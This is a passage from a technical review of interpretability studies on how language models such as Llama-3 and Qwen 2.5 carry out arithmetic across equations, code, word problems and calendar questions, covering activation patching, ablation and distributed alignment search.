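Patching the same number of random neurons repaired almost nothing. For addition and subtraction, lists of about 50 neurons per layer were enough, so the transfer involved at most 800 neurons. The multiplication figures rest on a good number of cases, since the model solves 543 more products as code than as equations, which means at least 543 fail as equations but succeed as code. For division, Naganna and colleagues suggest that longer lists bring in neurons whose code-specific activations interfere with the answer. They also advise caution about division because it has few distinct answers.

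They conclude that most failures in one format come from different activation states of a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. However, the rates in the table all concern failed equations, which have no story to misread, so they don't show how often the same transfer would correct the answer to a word problem in which the model had chosen the wrong operation.

### A shared calculation or a shared way of writing the answer

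Neurons' output vectors don't change with the format, so neurons that supported 158 in the code run will also support it in the equation run if they have the same activations. The repair shows that the formats share a way of writing the answer, and that the error in a failed equation comes from the input to those neurons. It doesn't show whether the formats share earlier steps, because copying the activations would work just as well if the model calculated 158 by entirely separate routes that met only at the neurons that turn a finished result into the token 158. Some earlier steps probably differ, since other researchers found that an attention route that serves plain sums fails on code and word problems.

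There is good evidence that late neurons often handle a finished result. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, patched GPT-J's MLP blocks between questions with different answers, and then between questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. At the final token, patching the blocks around layer 20 had a large effect in the first case and a much smaller one in the second, as we would expect if those blocks carry the result and not the operands. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found a similar split in GPT-J, with layers 14 to 18 building the sum and layers 19 to 27 reading it and writing the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Arithmetic in the Wild* traces the addition to neurons in layer 18. Thirteen of the sixteen layers in the transfer experiment come after layer 18.

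The transfer also included the last layer. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), a study of logical puzzles, did not patch that layer because replacing the answer token's state there nearly copies the other run's output. Naganna and colleagues replaced only selected neurons, not the whole state, but they selected them by how much swapping their activations changed the answer. A high repair rate partly results from that selection.

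A failed equation may also need only a little more support for the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect equations in Llama3-8B and found that the incorrect ones had, on average, slightly more neurons with matching rules, but those neurons gave the right answer less total support. This agrees with Naganna and colleagues' view that the right neurons are present but in the wrong state, at least within equations. Stronger activations from any successful run with the same answer might therefore be enough to correct the failure.

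The keep-only test is better evidence for a shared calculation than the transfer. In bare equations, attention brings the two numbers to the final token only in layers 15 and 16. Nearly all other neurons from layer 16 upwards were ablated, so the shared ones probably had to both combine the numbers and write the answer. For addition and subtraction, they did so almost as well as the full model. The argument is weaker for code and word problems, where the model may partly combine the numbers at earlier tokens, and for multiplication, where the shared neurons recovered performance more slowly.

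Naganna and colleagues designed a mismatched control that could help to settle the matter, in which the activations come from a problem with different numbers, but their discussion of the results gives no recovery rate for it. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) uses the same kind of control to test whether a repair requires activations from the matching problem or works with those from any problem in the other condition. Mismatched activations did have some effect in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), which used 32 word problems. It took activations from runs in which a model reasoned step by step and put them into runs in which it didn't. Activations from a different question also moved the output towards that of the step-by-step run, though less than those from the same question.

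For arithmetic, the control would need to record which number the model gives as well as whether it is right. Suppose the failed equation is 226 − 68 and the activations come from code for 431 − 100. An answer of 158 would mean that the transfer had put the neurons into a generally better state for subtraction, while 331 would mean that it had carried over the other problem's result. A second test could use activations from code for 100 + 58, which has the same result as the failed equation but a different operation and different numbers. If these repaired the equation as often as activations from code for 226 − 68 did, the transferred neurons would be carrying the number 158 and nothing specific to the calculation. Restricting the transfer to layers 16 to 18 would show whether any of the repair comes from neurons that work on the operands.

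## Word problems: identifying the operation before calculating

To calculate 226 − 68 from a story about a baker, a model first has to infer from "sells" that the problem calls for subtraction. The neuron experiments by Naganna and colleagues don't show where this inference happens. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for it in Llama-3 8B and two Qwen 2.5 models in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* CoT, or chain of thought, is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. In Llama-3 8B, the operation reaches the final token at layers 13 to 14, and the numbers follow at layers 15 to 16. MLP blocks then calculate the answer, starting at about layer 18. Cheng and colleagues call this order "abstract-then-compute".

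### 3,600 short stories

A language model wrote 1,200 templates, half with one operation and half with two. Cheng and colleagues filled them with first names and whole numbers up to 50 to make 3,600 problems. The templates come in sets, and those within a set differ as little as possible, so the researchers can change the operation while keeping most of the story. In one pair, somebody finds x seashells at the beach, and then either finds y more the next day or loses y to the tide.

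One pair among the published examples has its labels swapped. Saving photos on a drive with x gigabytes free is labeled as addition, and gaining cloud storage is labeled as subtraction. A few errors like this would weaken the average effects but would be unlikely to produce a regular sequence of stages.

Llama-3 8B answered only 16.5% of the two-operation problems correctly, so the results for this model cover only single-operation problems. Cheng and colleagues used the instruction-following version of the model, not the base model that Naganna and colleagues studied.

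### Operation, numbers, result

The first measurement, logit attribution, is a logit lens that also reads the output of each attention and MLP block. Cheng and colleagues tracked the scores of the operands, the answer, and words such as "+" and "add" at the final token. Early layers gave general signs of an operator. Around layers 13 to 14, attention began to write the specific operator the story implied, and the scores of "+" and "−" diverged between addition and subtraction problems. The operands appeared at layers 15 to 16, and the answer appeared from layer 18, mainly in the output of the MLP blocks.

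An operator can affect the answer more than twenty layers before these scores clearly show it. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) gave GPT-NeoX-20B, an older 44-layer model, prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =". The plus sign reliably became the top token in the lens only after the attention block of layer 37. But replacing the attention output at layer 14 with that from a matching subtraction lowered the probability of the correct sum by more than 30%.

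Cheng and colleagues therefore also used activation patching. They took two problems with the numbers 5 and 3, one about buying and one about eating, whose answers are 8 and 2. They copied one activation at a time from the addition run into the subtraction run and computed:

effect = (D(patched) − D(subtraction)) / (D(addition) − D(subtraction))

D is the logit of 8 minus the logit of 2. Suppose D is 6 in the addition run and −4 in the subtraction run, and a patch to the subtraction run raises it to 1. The patch closes 5 of the 10 points between the runs, so its effect is 0.5. Patches to the attention output and to the whole state began to have an effect at about layer 13, which agrees with the logit attribution.

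The experiments on the later stages used pairs with the same operation but different numbers, such as 5 + 3 and 11 + 7. Attention mattered most at layers 15 and 16, where attention heads also deliver the operands of a bare equation. The effect of the MLP blocks peaked at layer 18, where *Arithmetic in the Wild* also places the addition in calendar questions. Layer 18 may not do the whole calculation, since later layers also add support for the answer in bare equations.

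### Moving an addition into a subtraction

The most informative experiment uses two word problems with different operations and different numbers, one equivalent to 5 + 3 and the other to 11 − 7. Cheng and colleagues ran the model on the first problem and saved the final token's state after every layer. They then ran it on the second problem, replaced the final token's state at one layer with the saved one, and ran the remaining layers. The other tokens kept their own states, so later attention blocks could still retrieve 11 and 7 from them.

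The result depends on how much of the first problem the final token holds when the researchers copy its state:

| Layer of the patch | What the copied state contains | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 13–14 | Addition, but not yet the numbers | 18 (11 + 7) becomes more likely, with a peak at layer 14 |
| 15–16 | Addition, with 5 and 3 arriving | 18 becomes less likely and 8 (5 + 3) more likely |
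| 18 | Addition and both numbers | 8 is almost certain |

The probability of 4, the correct answer to the second story, falls from layer 13 onward. The same pattern appeared with other combinations of operations.

The model's shift toward 18 is strong evidence that the operation carries over without the first story's numbers. Because the first story contains neither 11 nor 7 and the second doesn't call for addition, the model has to apply the first story's operation to the second story's numbers to favour 18. The model's own layers do this calculation, so the result can't come from a trained probe doing the arithmetic.

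The layer 18 result is weaker evidence of where the calculation happens, because the copied state includes the numbers 5 and 3, and later layers could still be adding them. It does show that after layer 18 the model no longer has to move information from the story to the final token. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found a similar boundary near layer 17 in the base model on bare three-digit additions.

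Cheng and colleagues tracked the probabilities of only three answers, 18, 8 and 4. Tracking 14 as well could show whether the model brings in the numbers in the same order for word problems as for equations. In bare equations, attention brings in the second number at layer 15 and the first at layer 16. If the same happens in word problems, a state copied after layer 15 would already contain the 3, and attention would still bring in the 11 at layer 16, so the model should briefly favour 14.

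### Letters in place of numbers

In a second version, the saved state came from a story with letters, such as one in which the tide washes away y of x seashells and the correct answer is x − y. Cheng and colleagues copied the model's final-token state from this story into one that amounts to 5 + 3. Starting at layer 13, the patch made 2 (5 − 3) more likely and 8 less likely, and at layer 15, 2 became more likely than 8. Patches at later layers made 2 less likely again, probably because the copied state was by then close to producing the letter "x".

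The first token of "x − y" is "x", so the model can predict it without the minus sign. The middle layers had still carried information about subtraction to the final token. This makes it harder to explain the operation stage as preparation for the next output token, although the answer's later onset could still reflect such preparation.

At first, the stories with letters and with numbers were nearly identical apart from the operation, so a patch might have worked only because the two sentences had the same structure. When Cheng and colleagues paired unrelated templates instead, the curves hardly changed. Moving multiplication or division from a story with letters into an addition story also changed the model's preferred answer. The final token's state at these layers therefore represents the operation in a form that doesn't depend much on the story's wording.

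However, all of these problems were stories in English, and none of the experiments copied a state from a story into an equation or a line of code. A direct test would copy the layer 14 state from an addition story into "11 - 7 =" and check whether 18 became more likely. If it did, the model would be able to use a story's representation of the operation when solving an equation. Otherwise, the two formats would represent the operation differently, though they might still share the later calculation.

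### How different formats could reach the calculation together

These stages suggest why word problems had no later onset than equations in Naganna and colleagues' experiment. The model doesn't need the operation at a story's final token until about layer 13, so it has a dozen layers to work out what "sells" implies, and it can do so at the story's own tokens. An equation requires far less of this work, but its onset is no earlier if attention still brings in the numbers at layers 15 and 16. The model may therefore identify the operation differently in the two formats, but do so before the calculation in both.

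The shared onset at layer 19 fits well with Cheng and colleagues' results, because it comes just after the layer where they found the strongest MLP effect, though the two papers may number layers differently.

The keep-only experiment is better evidence that the formats share neurons, since equal timing doesn't show this. Cheng and colleagues explain how the shared neurons could receive a usable operation from a story even when the operation isn't named in it.

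The account also predicts that the shared onset should fail for stories that take the model more than a dozen layers to understand. The model would identify the operation late, and the answer would then become readable later or be wrong. Naganna and colleagues' filtered, one-step problems would include few such stories.

How the numbers reach the last token needs a separate explanation, since they appear in different places in a word problem and an equation. *All for One* (2025) reports that other tokens pass information to the last token in only a few middle layers.

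### Qwen models and longer problems

The operation also comes before the calculation in both Qwen models, but the stages fall at different depths:

| Model | Layers | Operation appears | Calculation begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 32 | 13–14 | 18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 18–20 | 22–23 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 29–32 | 36 |

Calculation begins a little over halfway through the layers in Llama and about three quarters of the way through in the Qwen models. Tokenization may contribute to the difference, because a Qwen model needs only the first digit of its answer at the final token.

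Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, object that Cheng and colleagues relied on short synthetic problems. They used variants of GSM8K, a set of school problems that take several steps, and divided the process more finely:

| Change at the final token | Llama-3.3-70B (80 layers) | Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) | Qwen 2.5 14B (48 layers) |
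|---|---|---|---|
| Names and objects from the story stop being readable | 22 | 11 | 23 |
| The plan of operations is complete | 36 | 27 | 31 |
| The numbers arrive | 40 | 32 | 37 |

In Qwen 2.5 14B, the plan is complete at layer 31, which is within the range where Cheng and colleagues found the operation (layers 29 to 32). This is a useful confirmation because the two studies used different problems and different methods for finding the boundaries.

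The 70B result is also close to the result for bare equations. Nikankin and colleagues could read the answers to bare equations from layer 39 in Llama3-70B, and Qu and Gomes found that the numbers in a school problem reach the final token at layer 40 in a later model of the same size. But the answers to school problems took longer to appear. A probe for whether a given number was the answer was at chance at layer 40 and reached 93% only at the last layer. Several steps of calculation could account for the slower rise. If so, answers in different formats would become readable at the same layer only when the formats require a similar amount of calculation after the numbers arrive.

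No probe could identify the plan directly, because one solution can take many equivalent forms. Qu and Gomes therefore patched between pairs of problems. They replaced the states of all the question's tokens at one layer with those from the other problem, then let the model write out its reasoning. In one set of pairs, the second problem required an extra operation. Patching had its full effect before layer 22 but only 21% of that effect by layer 36, when the model had already taken the operations from the original question. In another set, only the numbers differed, and the effect was still 62% at layer 39 before dropping to 26% at layer 40. The model therefore takes the operations from the question a few layers before it takes the numbers.

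They also switched off 297 attention heads in layers 23 to 36, chosen for their response to an irrelevant sentence in a problem. Accuracy on problems that the 70B model normally solves fell to 2%, compared with 98% when they switched off equally many random heads elsewhere. Of 60 sampled failures, 91% involved wrong or missing operations. One problem describes fog that takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles of a 42-mile city. The altered model calculated the time per mile correctly, but then answered 398 minutes for the whole city.

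### Whether formulation or calculation limits accuracy

Identifying the operations can also be easier than calculating the answer. Cheng and colleagues tested the two skills separately, using problems such as how much Weng earns for 50 minutes of work at $12 an hour. A model had to solve the word problem, evaluate 12 × (50/60), or write that expression without evaluating it. A fourth version replaced the numbers in the word problem with letters, and the correct expression was x × (y/60).

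Without written reasoning, Llama-3 and Qwen 2.5 models made fewer mistakes on GSM8K when they formulated an expression than when they evaluated one. Allowing written reasoning raised accuracy by these amounts, averaged over Llama-3 8B and the 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen models:

| Task | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Answer the story with a number | 62.8 |
| Evaluate the expression | 58.7 |
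| Write the expression with numbers | 17.6 |
| Write the expression with letters | 6.7 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that calculation limits accuracy more than formulation does when a model has to answer immediately. But their comparison gives formulation an advantage. A model writes an expression over many tokens, with a new pass through its layers for each, so it can decide on the 12 first and the 50/60 later. To evaluate the expression, it has to finish most or all of the work before it writes the first token of the answer. Even so, without written reasoning, Llama-3 8B gave the correct expression for only 45.7% of the GSM8K problems with letters, and Qwen 2.5 32B for 76.8%.

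On SVAMP, however, where each problem takes only one step, even the 1B and 3B Llama models evaluated expressions well, often better than they formulated them. Calais, Franco and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Text and Math in Word Problems*, also found that small models had more trouble with the text than with the calculation. On GSM8K and problems from a Brazilian university entrance exam, these models were two to seven times as accurate when the same problems were written as equations.

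Naganna and colleagues' problems also take one step, so difficulty understanding the story could limit accuracy on them more than the GSM8K results suggest. Their multiplication results fit this for the two larger Llama models but not for the 1B model.

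## How the numbers reach the final token, and where the route differs by format

Attention has to bring the numbers in a prompt to its final token. They could take many routes, because every token can attend to every earlier token in all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B. In *All for One*, Siddarth Mamidanna and colleagues blocked as many of these routes as they could without stopping the model from solving sums such as 42 + 20 + 15. A very short route was enough for plain sums, but it failed almost completely on word problems and Python code.

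### Two ways to block information

The first technique, context-aware mean ablation, deals with the early layers. After a chosen number of layers, it replaces each token's state with an average:

new state of a token = its average state over prompts with the same token in that place and other numbers before it

In "42 + 20 + 15 =", the ablation replaces the state of 20 with its average over prompts that begin with sums such as "7 + 20" and "93 + 20". The averaged state still represents 20 as the second term of a sum, but it contains nothing about the 42. Ordinary mean ablation would average over different second numbers as well. The first number keeps its exact state because nothing before it varies. Mamidanna and colleagues call this stage waiting, since no token's state contains information about another token's number until the stage ends.

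The second technique, attention-based peeking, masks attention in the later layers. An attention head scores every earlier token and converts the scores into weights with a softmax. The mask sets the scores of blocked tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. After the waiting stage, every token except the last can attend only to itself and the start-of-text token. The last token can attend to the whole prompt for a few transfer layers, after which the same restriction applies to it. The start-of-text token stays unmasked because attention heads normally put much of their weight on it, and blocking it ruins the model's performance.

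Faithfulness here is the share of the full model's correct answers that the stripped model also gets right. Nikankin and colleagues used a ratio of logits, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

### Fifteen layers of waiting, two of transfer

On A + B + C, with numbers from 0 to 100, Llama-3-8B kept nearly all its accuracy when tokens were prevented from using information from one another in layers 0 to 14. Accuracy collapsed when this restriction also covered layer 15. With the restriction ending at layer 14, the last token needed to attend to the others only in layers 15 and 16, and layers 17 to 31 could complete the calculation without further information from them. The model with these restrictions, which Mamidanna and colleagues call the All-for-One subgraph, had a faithfulness of 0.995.

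They also tested the two layers in the intact model, by stopping the last token from reading the other tokens in one layer at a time. Doing this at layer 15 caused a large drop on every type of calculation, and doing it at layer 16 harmed all but two. Yan found the same boundary with three-digit additions by setting the output of whole attention blocks to zero. With every attention block from layer 17 up switched off, the model kept at least 99.9% of its correct answers. Starting one layer lower destroyed nearly all of them. (Yan's tables count from 1 and call these layers 18 and 17, though the numbering varies within the paper.)

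Mamidanna and colleagues started with the 64 attention heads in layers 15 and 16 of the stripped model and repeatedly removed the least useful one. With only five heads left, the model still answered 95.5% of the A + B + C problems correctly. Three of the five each attend to one number. Head 21 in layer 16 attends to the first, head 13 in layer 15 to the second, and head 3 in layer 15 to the third. As in bare equations, the second and third numbers reach the final token one layer before the first. Removing heads from the full model in the same way left the same five, with 98.8% accuracy. The stripped model therefore seems to use the same route as the full model, rather than one created by the blocking.

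Baeumel and colleagues found further evidence that attention moves the numbers to the final token. In their logit lens measurements, each operand became the top-ranked token after some attention block in nearly half of the problems, but never after an MLP block.

The three-number result also shows that Llama-3-8B doesn't need running totals. In the stripped model, only the last token has access to both 42 and 20, so no earlier token could store their sum, 62, before 15 is added. The full model may still compute such totals, as Chen and colleagues' probes suggested for Qwen-72B. *Memory or Reasoning?* (2025) similarly concluded that, for mixed expressions, models parse the whole expression and then gather the information at the last token.

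The early layers still do necessary work. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four simpler ways of making tokens wait, including keeping each token's original embedding and running each token through the early layers on its own, and all four gave zero faithfulness. But these methods also remove the context a token normally picks up, such as that it belongs to a sum, or leave it in a state that the later layers never normally receive. A score near zero can therefore mean that the intervention damaged the states or that it blocked a route the model needs.

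### A longer transfer in Pythia and GPT-J

The same two layers worked less well for some two-number calculations, and in two older models the transfer took longer:

| Model | Transfer layers | A + B | A − B | A × B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15–16 | 0.854 | 0.987 | 0.710 | 0.887 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15–16 | 0.771 | 0.889 | 0.503 | 0.779 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 9–15 | 0.620 | 0.551 | 0.780 | 0.490 |
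| GPT-J | 9–16 | 0.647 | 0.506 | 0.794 | 0.440 |

Pythia and GPT-J had no sharp boundary between settings that worked and those that failed. Their tokens could wait at most about 11 layers before performance became poor, and after that wait the last token needed many more layers to collect the numbers. The high multiplication scores cover few problems, since the full Pythia model gets only 13% of the products right and the full GPT-J model 32%.

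In Llama-3-8B, Pythia and GPT-J, the transfer ends within a layer of the onset that Nikankin and colleagues found for bare equations. The onset therefore seems linked to the arrival of the numbers even in models where they arrive gradually. The match is only approximate for the older models, because Mamidanna and colleagues chose the best settings from a grid where the changes were gradual.

### Stories and programs break the stripped model

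Mamidanna and colleagues then tested the stripped Llama-3-8B on addition and subtraction problems in other formats, keeping the layer setting they had found for A + B + C. In this table, "full" is the intact model's accuracy and "faithful" is the stripped model's faithfulness.

| Format | Addition prompt | A + B, full | A + B, faithful | A − B, full | A − B, faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation | A+B= | 0.962 | 0.854 | 0.899 | 0.987 |
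| Verbal | The sum of A and B is | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Question | What is the sum of A and B? Answer: | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| Instruction | If you add A to B, you will get | 0.999 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.905 |
| Word problem | John has A cookies. Jane has B cookies. Together they have | 0.998 | 0.005 | 0.994 | 0.020 |
| Python | a = A; b = B; print(a + b) # should print | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.020 |

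The full model solves the stories and programs almost perfectly, so the blocking causes the failure. Neither words nor distance alone explains it, since the question format puts several tokens between the numbers and the answer. However, each format has only one template per operation, so the word-problem result is based on just two stories, both about cookies.

Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that word problems and Python require semantic understanding, for which the model needs additional components. Naganna and colleagues repeat this interpretation.

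The scores don't show whether the stripped model lost the numbers or the operation. Of the 5,151 subtractions between numbers from 0 to 100 with a result of at least 0, 101 have the result 0, so a model that had lost both numbers and always answered 0 would score 2%, as in the table. A model that kept the numbers but added them would also score 2%, because it would be right whenever the second number was 0. A list of the wrong answers would distinguish these cases. A stripped model that answered 62 for 42 − 20 would have lost the operation, while one that gave the same answer whatever the numbers were would have lost the numbers.

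### Missing understanding or missing numbers?

The averaging should leave most of the understanding in place. Only the numbers vary between the prompts of a template, so whatever the model works out from "Together they have" is the same in every prompt and survives in the average. If Mamidanna and colleagues averaged the stories in the same way as the equations, the tokens of a story with 42 and 20 cookies would come out of the waiting stage like this:

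| Token | Numbers that vary in its average | What its state can still contain |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | None | 42, and that John has this many |
| First "cookies" | First | That John has some number of cookies |
| 20 | First | 20, and that Jane has this many |
| Second "cookies" | First and second | That Jane has some number of cookies |
| Final token | First and second | That the answer is a total |

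The final token can still contain the operation, which Cheng and colleagues found there by layer 14. The number tokens still contain 42 and 20, and the final token may read them in layers 15 and 16. The averaging does remove any copy of a number on another token.

The loss may therefore come from operand information that the model copies early to other tokens, though Mamidanna and colleagues did not test this. In the story, attention in the early layers could copy 42 to the word "cookies", so that this token represents 42 cookies. If the final token normally gets the number from "cookies", it would get only an average number of cookies. In "The sum of 42 and 20 is", no noun follows the numbers, so the final token could read them directly from their own tokens.

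In the Python template, the model would most naturally copy the numbers to the letters a and b inside the print command. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) studied a transformer trained on short programs that assign values to variables and then ask for one of them. Patching traced the value from the assignments to the variable's name in the question, and to the colon after it. If Llama also copies 42 to the second "a" before layer 15, the averaging would erase that copy. A program with the numbers inside the command, such as print(42 + 20), would not need the copy, but the published tests don't include such a program.

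Some general evidence suggests that models copy information onto neighbouring tokens. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) found that models often keep important context on punctuation and small function words. Deleting these from a prompt consistently lowered performance, though deleting words also makes a text harder to understand. A full stop after "cookies" could store context in the same way.

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, provide evidence for a different explanation. They gave Qwen3-8B short prompts that contained a name and asked the model to repeat it. When they stopped the other tokens from reading the name, the model often failed to reproduce it, even though the final position could still read it directly. In two of the five templates, the final position's attention to the name fell sharply, and restoring that attention repaired nearly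 all the failures. But when only the final position lost access to the name, the model could almost never recover it from the other tokens. The other tokens mostly guided attention to the name and didn't store it.

Numbers in a story might work the same way, with "cookies" only directing the final token to 42. Averaging should then do less harm, because every prompt built from the template has a number in the same position, so a signal marking that position would survive. He and colleagues cut the connection entirely, which removes both that signal and the name. Their result therefore explains the cookie failure less well than early copying does, unless the signal depends on which number it is. They also tested names rather than numbers, and in a different model.

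The stripped model has two other restrictions. From layer 15, tokens other than the last can't exchange information, and from layer 17, the last token can't collect any more from the others. Solving a word problem might require either process. Mamidanna and colleagues varied the number of waiting and transfer layers for sums written in symbols, but they report results for word problems and code at only one setting. Success on word problems with a shorter wait would mean the model needs some exchange between tokens in the early layers, while success with more transfer layers would mean only that the numbers arrive later.

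A more direct test would exempt the first "cookies" and the full stop after it from the averaging, and do the same for the second number. If the stripped model then answered 62, the numbers had been on those tokens. If it still failed, the cause would have to involve the later restrictions or some form of understanding that the averages don't preserve.

### Different early routes, one arrival time

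Early copying could occur even with a shared onset, because it takes place at the tokens of the story or program, where a probe on the final token can't detect it. Cheng and colleagues saw the numbers of a word problem reach the final token in the same two layers required for plain sums. Late arrival is therefore unlikely to explain the cookie failure, though they didn't identify which tokens attention fetched the numbers from.

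Qu and Gomes didn't either, in Llama-3.3-70B. When they copied only the attention output at the final token from a problem with other numbers, the effect on the answer reached 0.32 at layer 40, on a scale where 1 is full transfer, and fell back to zero immediately afterwards. So the transfer can be as brief in stories as in equations. When they patched the question, they patched all its tokens at once, so the results don't separate the effect of a number from that of the noun beside it.

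Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, give a complete example of two early routes that lead to the same calculation. They trained a two-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. The numbers appear either directly or as variables assigned earlier in the prompt. For a variable, the final token first picks up the variable's name. In the second layer, it copies the number from the number token that carries the same name. Both kinds of problem then use the same MLP block, and the states that enter it are nearly identical for 3 + 4 and for b + 4 when b is 3. Probes succeed only after this block.

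In Exoo and colleagues' model, a probe would necessarily find the same onset for direct numbers and variables, despite the extra lookup, because the model has only one MLP block. Llama-3-8B has 16 MLP blocks from layer 16 up, and any of them could do part of the addition. The lookup might still work under context-aware mean ablation, since each number token would keep its own number and the name assigned to it. If Llama resolved variables this way, and in the right layers, the stripped model should have solved the Python prompts.

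Naganna and colleagues list operand routing across formats as an open question. A first experiment could remove the five heads that matter for A + B + C while the model solves the cookie problem, to test whether stories depend on the same heads. The heads' attention weights would show whether they attend to 42 or to "cookies".

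## Months, weekdays and hours: one addition mechanism at one layer

A model could answer "What month is six months after August?" by adding, even though the answer isn't a number. August is month 8, and 8 + 6 is 14, which is two months past the end of the year, so the answer is February. *Arithmetic in the Wild*, by Sheridan Feucht, Tal Haklay and colleagues, presents strong evidence that Llama-3.1-8B works this way. The same few neurons add in questions about months, weekdays and hours as in plain sums, and the researchers could move a sum from a calendar question into an equation and vice versa.

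*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that Llama 3 8B arranges the months in a circle at the token that names the month. This gave good reason to expect a different mechanism, in which the model might add six months to August by rotating it halfway around the circle. But a model can have such a circle without using it to answer, since GPT-2 has one too and hardly ever gets these questions right.

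Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes are also evidence against rotation. A circle has no beginning, so four months after November should be as easy as four months after January. Feucht and colleagues found that the model answers every month question correctly if the result falls in the same year, but only 55% if it passes December. Hours show the same pattern (100% and 61%), as do weekdays (95% and 65%). Some of these questions have offsets of up to two full cycles, which are harder anyway, but even with offsets of at most twelve months, the model misses about a third of the questions that pass December.

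### Swapping October for April

To find where the model combines the month and the offset, the researchers needed to change one without the other. Patching single neurons may not manage this, because a model can spread both quantities over the same neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so its two neurons each hold a mixture:

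| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Total | Output (true above 1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |

Changing the first input from 0 to 1 should change the output to "true". Copying neuron 1 from the second run into the first gives a total of only 1.54, so the output stays "false". If we first rotate the pair of neurons back by 20 degrees, each coordinate equals one input, and swapping the first coordinate changes the output to "true".

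Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns a suitable rotation by gradient descent. In Llama-3.1-8B it learns a matrix R with up to 16 columns, each a direction in the 4,096-dimensional residual stream. The swap changes the state only along those directions:

new state = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁)

Here h₁ is the state in the prompt that the model is answering, and h₂ is the state at the same layer in another prompt. Suppose the model is answering "two months after April", which is June, and h₂ comes from "six months after October", which is April. The expected answer depends on what the directions in R hold:

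| Quantity that R holds | Question after the swap | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input month | Two months after October | December |
| Offset | Six months after April | October |
| Output month | Six months after October | April |

Training adjusts R to make the expected answer more likely and leaves the model unchanged. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of test pairs for which the model gives the expected answer. Feucht and colleagues trained R separately for each task and quantity after every attention and MLP block, using 3,584 pairs for training and 512 for testing. They made every swap at the final token.

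DAS searches for directions that make the swap work, so a single high score is weak evidence about the model. A sudden change in score between neighbouring layers is stronger evidence, because the search had the same freedom at every layer.

### Before and after the layer 18 MLP

The change comes at layer 18, counting from 0:

| Task | Input month, day, hour or first number, before the MLP | Offset or second number, before the MLP | Output, after the MLP |
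|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The paper's text reports IIA above 95% for both calendar inputs, which slightly overstates the results for the month and the hour. Just after the MLP, IIA for the input month falls by about 80 points. The month can no longer be changed separately from the offset, as we would expect if the MLP has combined them.

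Plain addition fits less well because its two numbers are already hard to separate before the MLP. Both numbers in a bare equation reach the final token by layer 16, so the MLP blocks of layers 16 and 17 may have started to combine them. In a calendar question, the second input, the day, seems to arrive later. When the researchers copied the final token's whole state at layer 15 from "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday", the model answered Saturday, which is two days after Thursday, 81% of the time. The offset had therefore reached the final token by layer 15, but the day had not. Patching the day at its own token kept working until about layer 17, which suggests that attention in layer 18 finishes moving it to the final token. Equations and calendar questions would then receive their inputs at different layers but still depend on the same MLP block.

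### From a sum to February, and from August to 14

If calendar questions and equations share a code for the sum, the researchers should be able to move a sum from one to the other. They combined the output directions that DAS had found for the two tasks, at most 24 for months and plain addition, and swapped the model's state along them.

With the state from "6+8=" inserted into a month question, the model should answer February whatever the question was. When the state was inserted at layer 18, the model gave the predicted answer in at least 40% of cases for every calendar task. For months, this rate was about the same as its accuracy on ordinary month questions with the same sums. It answered with a month rather than "14", so the later layers had translated a number from an equation into a calendar term.

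The opposite swap shows the sum the model had computed before that translation. When the state from "six months after August" was put into an unrelated addition, the model usually answered 14 or 114. Across month questions, it gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month. The extra 100 probably appears because calendar sums are small, so a calendar question leaves the hundreds digit unspecified.

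The model also represented the sums 3 and 15 differently, although both mean March. For month questions, DAS was trained only on the resulting month, so its training gave no incentive to separate the two sums. A circle of twelve would place both at the same point, so this result is hard to explain unless the model first computes an ordinary sum.

These swaps are much better evidence for a shared computation than equal onset layers, though they cover only addition in one model.

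### A number as a set of angles

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from the interpretability company that led the work, explains the form that the sum takes. The model represents a number by its position on several circles, each of which records the remainder after division by some period. The number 17 sits at 1 on the circle of period 2, at 2 on the circle of period 5 and at 7 on the circle of period 10. To add 6 and 8, the model can treat each circle separately:

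| Period | 6 | 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

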